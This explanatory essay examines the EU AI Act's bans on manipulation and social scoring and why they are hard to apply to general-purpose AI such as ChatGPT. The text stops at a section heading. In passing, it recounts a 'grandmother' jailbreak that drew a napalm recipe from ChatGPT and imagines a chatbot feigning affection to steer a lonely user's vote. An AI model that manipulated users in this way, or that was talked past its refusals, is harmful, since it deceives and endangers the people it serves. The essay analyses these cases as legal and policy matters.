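# The EU AI Act's bans on manipulation and social scoring, and why they are hard to apply to general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT

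## What does the AI Act ban, and what counts as general-purpose AI?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds companies in every member state without separate national laws. It covers companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and companies abroad whose systems produce output used in the EU. It does not cover military, defence or national security uses, or most research and testing before a product's release.

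Most of the Act sets conditions that companies must meet to sell or use AI systems. Article 5 instead bans certain practices outright, including harmful manipulation and social scoring, and violations carry the Act's highest fines. An AI product with a single purpose, such as sorting job applications, is fairly easy to check against these bans. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, is harder to check because it has many uses. It can write a lesson plan, a computer program or, if its safeguards fail, a fraudulent email. How well the bans can govern such a product depends first on what they cover and on what the Act counts as general-purpose AI.

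### Four levels of risk, and separate rules for models

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four levels of risk for AI systems. (The Commission is the EU's executive. Its guidelines do not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.)

The top level covers the practices that Article 5 prohibits. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet strict requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. Examples on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The third level carries transparency duties, which 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in a Chinese business outlet. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with an AI, deepfakes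 need a visible label, and AI-made content needs a mark that other software can detect. The fourth level covers everything else, which is most AI. It carries no specific requirements, though companies may sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

The AI Act's risk levels overlap, which the Commission's pyramid diagram doesn't show. Credit scoring is normally high-risk, and therefore legal if it meets certain requirements. But a credit score that meets every condition of the social scoring ban is illegal, even if its paperwork is in order. Similarly, a chatbot that tells users it is an AI can still break the ban on manipulation.

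Sorting by risk also depends heavily on knowing what a system is for. That works for a CV sorter but poorly for a technology that other companies will build into thousands of different products, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their providers must document the models and share information with the companies that build on them, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These rules apply alongside the four risk levels, and a product such as ChatGPT can fall under both at once. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) places general-purpose models in their own tier between the banned and the high-risk, which is a useful simplification but a little misleading.

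### The list of prohibited practices

Article 5 originally had eight points:

1. Harmful manipulation: using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.
2. Exploitation of vulnerabilities: taking advantage of people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, with the same threshold of harm.
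3. Social scoring: rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.
4. Crime prediction: assessing the risk that a person will commit an offence solely from profiling or personality traits.
5. Face scraping: building facial recognition databases by untargeted collection of images from the internet or CCTV.
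6. Emotion recognition: inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
7. Biometric categorisation: sorting individuals by their bodily data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.
8. Live biometric identification: recognising people at a distance in public places for law enforcement, outside a few exceptions such as the search for missing persons.

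The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (here, the 2026 amendment), added two more bans, one on making realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent, and one on making child sexual abuse material. The amended text therefore lists ten bans. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out that text with the changes marked. The Commission's overview page counts nine bans because it treats the two additions as one.

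The bans differ in how closely they specify a technology. Numbers 4 to 8 each involve a recognisable function, such as matching faces or inferring emotions, and the European Commission describes them in its 2025 guidelines as tied to a very specific purpose. Numbers 1 to 3 are less specific. Manipulation, for example, can happen through a recommendation feed, a toy or a chatbot, and whether it is prohibited depends mainly on how it affects the person.

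A system that Article 5 does not ban can still break data protection, consumer or discrimination law. The Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under Article 5.

### Models and systems

ChatGPT and GPT fall under different definitions in the Act, although people use the names interchangeably in everyday speech. These definitions determine which rules apply.

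Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data as a typical feature. It applies however the company releases the model, but excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The article does not specify how many tasks make a "wide range". The GPT models behind ChatGPT clearly qualify, since they write, translate, summarise and program.

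An AI system is what people actually use. Article 3(1) defines it as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as text, predictions or decisions, that can influence the world around it. The Act's preamble distinguishes systems from models. *Recital 97*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. Kuenzler and Schmid give the example of ChatGPT, a system OpenAI makes by adding an interface, moderation tools and set ways of working to a model. Because ChatGPT is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes, it is a general-purpose AI system under Article 3(66).

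One model can be part of many systems. Suppose a bank licenses a GPT model and builds an assistant that only answers questions about mortgages. The model is still general-purpose, but the assistant is an AI system with a narrow purpose. The bank offers that system under its own name and is responsible for it.

The distinction between models and systems matters because each point of Article 5 prohibits doing something with "an AI system" or "AI systems", and none mentions models. A model that is capable of manipulating people therefore does not breach Article 5 merely by existing. The bans can apply once it is part of a system that someone supplies or uses. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines state that the prohibitions apply to any AI system, whether it has a specific intended purpose or many possible ones. When a company builds its own model into its own product, as OpenAI does with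 ChatGPT, the model rules and the system rules both apply.

The line between a model and a system is less clear when developers get access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. The Act's preamble lists APIs among the ways to place a model on the market, while the 2025 guidelines list them among the ways to supply a system. A developer using an API could therefore be getting either one, presumably depending on how much the seller has added around the model.

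### Who does what: providers, deployers and three kinds of act

The Act assigns responsibility by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether free or for money. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. A deployer is a person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority. A recruitment agency that drafts its rejection letters with ChatGPT is a deployer. Its employees are not deployers, because they work under its control. A student who asks the chatbot for help with an essay is not one either, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. One company can hold both roles, as OpenAI does when its staff use ChatGPT for work.

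The Act also defines a system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The intended purpose is largely set by the provider, because it is the use specified in the provider's instructions, advertising and sales material, and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Both are fairly clear for a face scanner at an airport gate. But a chatbot marketed as able to help with nearly anything has a very wide intended purpose, and it is hard to tell which uses fall outside it.

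Nine of the ten points in Article 5 cover three kinds of act:

- Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time, in the course of business. Payment is irrelevant, and so is the channel: a website, an API, a download and a physical product all qualify.
- Putting into service means supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer, or for the supplier's own use, for its intended purpose. A public authority that builds a fraud-scoring tool in-house and starts running it has put it into service without ever selling it.
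- Use has no definition in the Act. The European Commission reads it broadly in the 2025 guidelines, as any use at any moment after release, including misuse that the provider could not have foreseen.

Live biometric identification by law enforcement is the only practice for which Article 5 prohibits just the use, so a company may still sell the equipment, subject to the high-risk rules. For manipulation and social scoring, a provider can break the law by releasing a system, and a deployer can break it by using one.

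### When the rules took effect

The Act has arrived in stages, and its drafting straddled the release of ChatGPT.

- April 2021: The Commission proposed the Act.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose popularity took EU legislators by surprise, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. Only six days later the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the draft. The European Parliament followed in June 2023 and the two reached a deal that December, as the legislative history on europeansources.info records.
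- 1 August 2024: The Act entered into force, though almost none of its rules applied yet.
- 2 February 2025: The eight original bans began to apply. The Commission's guidelines on them bear a date two days later.
- 2 August 2025: The rules for general-purpose models began to apply to new models, together with the Act's general provisions on fines. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.
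- 2 August 2026: The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine the companies behind them, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. Most transparency duties started the same day.
- 2 December 2026: The two new bans began to apply, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced.

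The main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them until December 2027 for systems such as CV sorters and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

The original bans applied for six months before anyone could be fined under the Act for breaking them. National enforcement then started slowly. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for policing the AI market, according to a European Parliament briefing, although the deadline had been August 2025. The Commission moved faster on models. Its AI Office, which supervises them, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

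### What a breach can cost

A company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that breaks the rules for general-purpose AI models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a prohibited practice and €300 million for breaking the model rules.

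For a prohibited practice, the maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000. The Commission can fine a model provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For breaches of the bans, intention or negligence is one of several factors under Article 99 in deciding whether to fine and how much.

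Breaches of the high-risk and transparency duties carry the same fines as breaches of the model rules, €15 million or 3%, so only the bans carry higher fines. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says authorities should interpret the scope of the bans narrowly because they interfere most with the freedom of others and bring the highest fines.

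## Why were the bans written around harmful uses?

Article 5 bans particular uses of AI but leaves the technology itself legal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the article prohibits "practices", while the Act's chapter on high-risk AI classifies systems. For example, an employer may not use emotion recognition software to track how staff feel, but a shop may use it on customers if the shop follows the Act's other rules and data protection law.

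This way of writing law resembles the harm principle, an idea from nineteenth-century political philosophy, although the Commission gave reasons of its own.

### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the principle that society may use force or legal penalties against a person only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is not a sufficient reason, and neither is other people's opinion of what would be right. Mill limited the principle to adults because children may need protection from their own actions.

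Mill applied the idea to poison. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could rightly ban its manufacture and sale. But poison also has innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would block those too. Mill preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and stated purpose. People could then still buy poison for honest purposes, and the law would punish those who used it to poison someone.

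Software that writes fluent text is useful to both teachers and fraudsters, so the AI Act relies mostly on labels, documentation and checks, and bans only specific practices.

A ban on manipulation fits Mill's view, even though it can protect people from the results of their own decisions. Mill left people free to run risks together only where their consent was "free, voluntary, and undeceived". Someone whom a machine has tricked into a decision has not given that kind of consent.

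### The Commission's reasons in 2021

The European Commission's argument was mostly about costs and markets rather than liberty, which was Mill's concern. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) compared several options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Limiting the requirements to risky uses would spare everyone else that expense. Most respondents to its 2020 consultation, which drew 1,215 contributions, also preferred a risk-based law to blanket regulation.

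The Commission also wanted a definition of AI that was "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". A law that bans one technique soon goes out of date, and developers can switch from that technique to a different one. The draft still had an annex listing AI techniques, which the Commission could update, but the final Act has no such list.

The method came from product safety law. EU rules for toys, lifts and machinery generally ask what a product is for, check it against that use before sale and keep watching it afterwards. The European Commission followed the same approach when it classified AI systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, which assumes that someone can say in advance what a system is for. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces much of the draft's wording to a 2008 EU decision on product safety, which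 helps explain why a ban on manipulation begins with "the placing on the market". The approach also suited the EU's legal powers. The proposal rested mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market, and the Commission argued that separate national AI laws would split that market.

Whether to have any bans was controversial. In 2018 the Commission appointed an expert group to advise it on AI. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, some members of the group said that industry pressure led it to drop the term "red lines" from its recommendations. The Commission included bans anyway and justified them by the EU's values. It kept the ban on manipulation narrow, arguing that data protection, consumer and digital services law could deal with other manipulation of adults.

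### How far Article 5 depends on harm

Only two of the eight original bans, on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The ban on social scoring requires only detrimental or unfavourable treatment, which is easier to show. If a landlord rejects a tenant because of a score built from unrelated data, nobody has to prove that the tenant's health or finances suffered.

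The other five bans depend on method, purpose or setting. The ban on face scraping comes closest to banning a technique, and it applies even if nobody uses the resulting database to hurt anyone.

These five can still fit the harm principle. A speed limit prevents harm even though it also applies to drivers who don't crash, and legislators may have judged these practices too dangerous as a class. But the official justification goes further. *Recital 28*, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the Act, states that the practices conflict with fundamental rights and with EU values such as human dignity, equality and democracy. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add freedom of thought, freedom of assembly and the presumption of innocence. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) also identifies the risk to fundamental rights and EU values as the basis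 of the bans. A practice can violate a person's dignity without leaving them worse off, so the violation need not be a harm in Mill's sense.

Article 5 therefore lists practices because of the values they violate, but bans manipulation only when the harm is significant. If manipulation violates human dignity, it is hard to see why it does so only then. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, objects more broadly that conditions and exceptions undermine the list, which she reads as a near-constitutional statement of how the EU thinks people should live together. These conditions and exceptions also make it hard to predict when the bans apply, although providers have to judge for themselves whether their products are covered.

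### The 2021 draft and its critics

The draft ban on manipulation covered AI systems that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. A second ban covered systems that exploited vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, gave the example of a toy whose voice assistant manipulates a child into doing something dangerous, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021).

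A Commission official gave another example, an inaudible sound played in lorry cabs that pushes drivers to drive for longer than is safe. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that such examples "border on the fantastical" and that the bans might have little practical effect. They used a definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly exploiting a weakness in another person's decision-making to further one's own ends, whether or not the victim is harmed. The draft dropped the condition about the manipulator's own ends and required harm instead, so it permitted manipulation that was profitable but caused no provable injury.

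They also found gaps in the harm condition. Harm can build up slowly, as when an app keeps a child scrolling for years, without any single event being serious enough to count. They noted that domestic abuse laws increasingly cover patterns of control instead of separate assaults. The draft covered harm to individuals but not to groups. It also excluded distortion caused by factors outside the system, which they took to include other users' behaviour, such as discriminatory ratings on a dating app.

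More than a year before ChatGPT's release, the intent condition already looked easy to evade, because few vendors would admit that they meant to distort behaviour. Some companies, for example, were marketing spyware for stalking partners as a way to keep track of children. A vendor could also sell a general-purpose system and let the customer configure it for manipulation.

They raised different objections to the social scoring ban. The draft covered only public authorities and those acting for them, yet losing access to a private delivery, telecoms or transport service can be as damaging as losing a public one. The ban also depended on whether the bad treatment happened in a "context" unrelated to the one the data came from, but the draft did not define "context". It was unclear, for example, whether credit card records and welfare claims shared a context because both involve money. Finally,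 the score had to be "leading to" the bad treatment, so a vendor could blame the authority that used the score, and the authority could reply that the score was never decisive.

### What changed in the final text

| | Draft of April 2021 | Final text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation: techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Manipulation and exploitation: link to the distorted behaviour | "in order to" | "with the objective, or the effect" |
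| Manipulation and exploitation: harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, with no list of types |
| Manipulation: who is harmed | The person or another person | The person, another person or a group |
| Exploitation: grounds of vulnerability | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |
| Social scoring: who may not do it | Public authorities, or others on their behalf | Anyone, public or private |
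| Social scoring: what the score rates | Trustworthiness | Social behaviour or personal characteristics |

Several of these changes appeared within months. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text dated 29 November, introduced the "effect" wording, extended the social scoring ban to private actors and added social or economic situation to the listed grounds of vulnerability. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups and the word "significant".

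The "effect" wording probably matters most. The draft would have required an authority to show how a company intended to affect people's behaviour, whereas under the final *Article 5*, evidence of the system's actual effect can be enough. The word "purposefully" keeps some intention in the ban, but it describes the technique, and it applies less clearly to subliminal or deceptive techniques than to manipulative ones. The Council of the European Union also said in its draft preamble that nobody needs to have intended the harm.

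The final Act covers more kinds of harm than the 2021 draft, but it adds a requirement that the harm be significant. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, mentions financial interests alongside physical and psychological health, so a victim's lost savings can now count.

The final text fully addresses the 2021 article's criticism about private social scoring and largely addresses its criticism about intent. It addresses the criticism about slow harm only in the preamble, which mentions harms that build up over time. The preamble also narrows the exception for outside factors to those that a company could not reasonably foresee and mitigate, so a dating company would find it harder to blame its users. The text still does not define "context" and still includes the phrase "leading to". Legislators kept the harm condition and raised its threshold. This does not prove that the article caused the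 changes, since other critics made similar complaints.

### Should a ban on manipulation require harm?

Charities use sad photographs to influence people, and fitness apps send repeated reminders. A harm threshold keeps most everyday influence of this kind outside a law with fines of up to 7% of turnover. The threshold became more important once legislators dropped the need to prove intent, because without the threshold a company could break the law through a design that influenced people more than the company expected.

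A harm threshold also gives companies and courts something to investigate, such as an injury or financial loss. Autonomy, a person's ability to make their own decisions, is harder to define. *Preserving Consumer Autonomy through European Union Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as central to EU consumer and data protection law, yet apparently lacking a proper definition.

Some critics thought the harm threshold did not do enough to protect legitimate uses of AI. In *EU’s AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, Grady (2022) argued that the draft ban would hold back such uses and was unnecessary because other laws already protected people. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius agreed that the draft added little to existing law, but wanted a ban with more practical effect.

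The case against the harm threshold is that manipulation can wrong people without injuring them. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argued that manipulation violates people's autonomy and treats them as things rather than ends in themselves. For example, a chatbot could pretend to be fond of a lonely user and gradually steer their vote. The user would lose no money and stay healthy, but would probably be angry to find out. Such a case could easily fall outside the ban because it may not significantly harm anyone in particular. The institute asked the EU to add harm to society to the list of harms, but legislators added only harm to groups.

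Much of this disagreement is about whether losing control of one's own decisions is itself a harm. Mill's principle doesn't settle this, because he wrote of injury to interests that ought to count as rights, and making up one's own mind could well be one of those interests. The threshold is therefore easier to defend as a practical rule about evidence than as a matter of principle.

A ban on manipulation need not require proof of harm. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point to Canadian privacy law, which lets companies use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. A similar test for manipulation could cover the lonely voter, but companies would find it harder to know in advance what was legal. The Act leaves manipulation below its harm threshold to other laws. The main EU law on unfair commercial practices covers dealings between businesses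 and consumers, so it would not normally help a voter whom a chatbot had misled about politics.

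## Why does a system without a fixed purpose fit badly into these bans?

The Commission drafted the bans with particular products in mind, such as a talking toy or a government scoring system. ChatGPT has no particular use, and critics have argued since 2021 that the Act handles such systems badly. Their argument has four steps:

1. A ban on harmful uses identifies what it forbids by a purpose, a technique or an effect on people.
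2. A general-purpose system has no single purpose, and the people who use it choose what it does.
3. Nobody can list all its harmful uses when the provider releases it.
4. A ban on the system would therefore catch either nothing or everything, and a ban on the use would come too late, after the system has spread.

Most of these critics were writing about the high-risk rules, which classify systems by intended purpose, not the bans in Article 5. Their argument is much stronger against the high-risk rules than against the bans.

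### An idea from product safety law

The Commission took its focus on purpose from product safety law. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) illustrates that law with geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce ground. Fabrics for roads and fabrics for dams have to meet different European standards. Manufacturers can manage this because they know which of the two they are making.

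The Act's high-risk rules also depend on how a system will be used. A provider must identify foreseeable risks, choose suitable training data and test for accuracy, all with that use in mind. Boine, a legal scholar, and Rolnick, a computer scientist, point out that these duties assume "the purpose comes first, and the system comes second". OpenAI built GPT-4 before its customers found purposes for it. It could hardly have chosen data to represent the right group of people without knowing whether a school, a bank or a border agency would use the model.

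This was already a problem when the Commission wrote its proposal. The Commission had set out its approach in a white paper in February 2020, and OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, that June. The Commission kept the same approach in its April 2021 proposal. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions shaped the later one.

*Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025), a University of Ottawa dissertation, includes a reworked version of the 2023 paper as a chapter, so it isn't independent support for that paper's argument. It also argues that a system's purpose is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A study it cites found that GPT-3 strongly associated the word "Muslim" with "terrorist". A chatbot with that bias can spread it while helping with homework, which no list of high-risk purposes would include.

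### Too late or too much

Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) made the fourth step of the argument in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. In their view, ChatGPT differed in context and scale from the AI that the Act was written for. OpenAI had not built it for a particular setting. Anyone who could write a message could use it, and it reached 100 million active users within months.

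They described a dilemma in the draft law. If the strict duties began only when a customer used a chatbot for something high-risk, they would begin too late, because biases and privacy violations in the training data would already have spread to many other products. But if every chatbot counted as high-risk because someone might use it that way, the law would burden many harmless uses.

Legislators had already moved between these two positions, as Boine and Rolnick recount. In November 2021 the Council's draft stated that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose in the legal sense, so releasing one would not in itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. In May 2022 the Council proposed nearly the opposite. Providers would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements if their systems might serve a high-risk use, though they could avoid this by adding a sentence to their instructions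 that explicitly excluded such uses. By the end of 2022 the Council had left the details to a later decision by the Commission.

### If a few clients screen CVs, is all of ChatGPT high-risk?

The final Act still classifies most high-risk systems by their intended purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an article by Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex, describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI forbids its customers to screen CVs with ChatGPT but makes an exception for a few valuable clients. The question is whether all of ChatGPT would then be high-risk, or only what those clients use.

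Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance told MLex that providers could distinguish between designing a system for a use and not preventing that use. On that view, ordinary ChatGPT would not be high-risk. Regulators might answer that a provider who allows CV screening in its terms has accepted it as one of the product's functions. A third possibility is that the clients' system counts as a separate one because its intended purpose is different.

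The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a fairly strict position on providers that present a system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would treat such a system as intended for those uses, and therefore as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not help if the provider's marketing promoted them. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes.

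The draft does not discuss the case of the few clients, but its test suggests that OpenAI could probably keep ordinary ChatGPT out of the high-risk category by ruling out CV screening in all its materials and selling those clients a separate product. If it sold everyone the same assistant and advertised it for recruitment, all of ChatGPT would be high-risk.

DLA Piper also writes that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose. This contradicts the Act, which defines intended purpose by what the provider says about the product. Users decide only how they use it. So the second step of the argument is right about use, but a general-purpose system can still have a very broad intended purpose in the legal sense.

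Even "CV screening" covers more than one use. According to DLA Piper, tools that score or rank candidates will typically be high-risk under the draft, while tools that only put CV data in order or find duplicates may not be. A recruiter could ask a chatbot to do both in one conversation.

In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Dantas says large AI companies have objected that the draft would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk. Dantas, who sits on a forum that advises the Commission on the Act, disagrees. He argues that providers can avoid the category by putting real limits on what their systems do, and that they already know how, since ChatGPT refuses to explain how to make a bomb.

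The bomb comparison is only partly convincing. Refusals can fail, and Boine and Rolnick describe a user who got a napalm recipe by asking ChatGPT to imitate a late grandmother who had been a chemical engineer. CV screening is also harder to block than bomb-making, because a request to rank job applicants looks much like any other request to compare documents. But the draft focuses on how a provider describes and sells its product, so it probably doesn't require a perfect filter.

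The fourth step is therefore too strong even for the high-risk rules. A provider can divide a general-purpose system into products with different permitted uses, although some customers will lose uses they value. MLex found that some providers had already begun to forbid high-risk uses in their licences. The Commission's position could still change. It took comments on the draft until July 2026 and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

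### The bans reach use and effect

Article 5 can prohibit a use of an AI system whether or not the system is high-risk, and nobody has to decide first what the system is for. Suppose a debt collection company sets up ChatGPT to tell people, falsely, that they will go to prison unless they pay today. Several of them hand over their rent money and lose their homes. The company's use of ChatGPT could break the ban on manipulation even if OpenAI's terms forbid it and nobody at OpenAI imagined it.

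The ban can apply to one use of a chatbot and not another because it covers use as well as sale, and effects as well as objectives. It would apply to the debt collector but not to a teacher who plans lessons with the same chatbot, so regulators would not have to choose between banning every use and allowing every use.

The wording of Article 5 supports this reading. The bans on crime prediction, face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation prohibit putting a system into service "for this specific purpose", a phrase that does not appear in the bans on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities and social scoring.

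A system's intended purpose still matters in some places, such as in deciding whether a company has put the system into service. The social scoring ban covers AI systems "for the evaluation or classification" of people. That wording is a better fit for a product built to score tenants than for a chatbot that could do so if a landlord asked.

The bans are hardest to apply when a provider releases a system. Releasing a manipulative system can be a breach if significant harm is reasonably likely, even before any occurs. A company that sells a sales chatbot can test how it treats customers, but OpenAI has to judge the likelihood of harm across millions of ChatGPT conversations whose subjects it does not choose.

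### How much can a provider foresee?

General-purpose models have shown abilities that surprised their makers. Boine and Rolnick note that OpenAI did not train GPT-4 to play chess, but it could play, although not well. They also cite an experiment in which Deep Ganguli and colleagues used a language model to reproduce the predictions of COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. A model built to predict text could therefore do something close to the crime prediction that Article 5 prohibits.

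Helberger and Diakopoulos went further and called it "simply impossible" to predict the risks of such powerful models. They criticised members of the European Parliament for concentrating on text and images that people might mistake for human work. They argued that the real problems could be quite different, such as disinformation, cybersecurity and people relying too much on ChatGPT for legal expertise.

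Helberger and Diakopoulos's own guesses were rather good. In May 2023, three months after their article, an American lawyer apologised for submitting court papers that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. By then, AI companies were also listing risky uses. Helberger and Diakopoulos note that OpenAI's categories included healthcare, finance and news. The provider of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, prohibited defamation, harassment and medical advice, none of which Article 5 mentions.

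People can often foresee the main kinds of harm, but not every case or how common each kind will be. That is often enough to write a law. Fraud is illegal even though no legislator has listed every way to commit it, and the ban on manipulation likewise describes techniques and effects without listing products. An incomplete list is a bigger problem for a provider testing its product before release, because it can test only for the harms it has thought of.

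### Why not just punish misuse?

Fraudsters use general-purpose tools such as telephones and word processors, and the law punishes the fraudsters without requiring the manufacturers to foresee every fraud. The bans on use treat AI the same way, since they can apply directly to the debt collector. If holding users responsible is enough, the lack of a fixed purpose does not matter much.

The comparison with older tools fails in two ways. First, some harm occurs without a user misusing the system, so there is nobody to punish for misuse. Boine mentions an American radio host whom ChatGPT falsely accused of embezzlement, though apparently nobody had asked it to defame him. Second, providers have more control over their products than the makers of older tools. A company cannot easily change a word processor it has sold on a disc, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it for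 everyone at once. When users published ways around ChatGPT's rules, OpenAI blocked them one by one, according to Boine and Rolnick, although new ones kept appearing. Providers do not have this control over models that people download and run themselves.

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) agrees that providers cannot foresee how people will use their models. Helberger and Diakopoulos, like most critics, wanted providers to have more duties from the start because the later uses were so varied. Ebers, a law professor whose paper had support from the technology industry group CCIA Europe, thinks that variety makes such duties unreasonable. He argues that a provider cannot assess a risk without knowing the application, so rules for models regulate the technology itself and contradict a law that is supposed to be based on risk. He accepts, however, that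 providers should tell the companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do.

Ebers is right that the model rules depart from the Commission's original approach, but this counts against the rules only if that approach suited general-purpose AI, which the other critics deny. He also underestimates what a provider can learn without knowing how its model will be used. Before any debt collector signs up, OpenAI can test whether its model will write a threatening message to a debtor. It cannot learn from such a test whether a particular company will send these messages or whether anyone will suffer significant harm.

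### Did the Act adapt?

Uuk (2026) defends the Act against its critics in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, arguing that legislators noticed the gap and filled much of it. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute and helped shape the rules he defends. The institute and others had warned about general-purpose AI in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and the Council took up the subject that November. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate duties for providers of foundation models, a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose models, and the final deal kept separate duties for models.

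This history answers part of the complaint that the law comes too late. The duties for models do not depend on how a customer uses them. Uuk also points to the voluntary Code of Practice, which lets the EU update what it expects of providers without amending the law. He concedes that everything depends on enforcement. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission has begun to test the new rules by asking OpenAI and Anthropic, another American AI company, about recent safety incidents.

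But the new duties help much less with applying the bans, because they don't make it any easier to tell whether a conversation was manipulative or a score unfair. The duty to reduce risks applies only to the most capable models and concerns large-scale dangers, such as major cyberattacks and biological weapons. A debt collector who frightens a few hundred people into handing over their rent money would probably be too small a danger to count. The ban on manipulation could still apply, but most likely only after those people had paid and someone had traced the messages back to the company.

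## Who answers for misuse, the maker or the user?

If a debt collection company uses ChatGPT to frighten people with false threats of prison, the company and OpenAI could both breach the ban on manipulation. The debt collector has used an AI system in a prohibited way, and OpenAI may have released a system without enough protection against such use. An authority could fine each for its own breach. The fines would not compensate the people who lost money. They would have to sue under product liability rules or national law, which the bans do not affect.

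The European Commission explains this division of responsibility in section 2.7 of its 2025 guidelines (paragraphs 39 to 41). It says the bans cover general-purpose systems, including those that other companies build into their own products. Each company should take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system.

### What the user must not do

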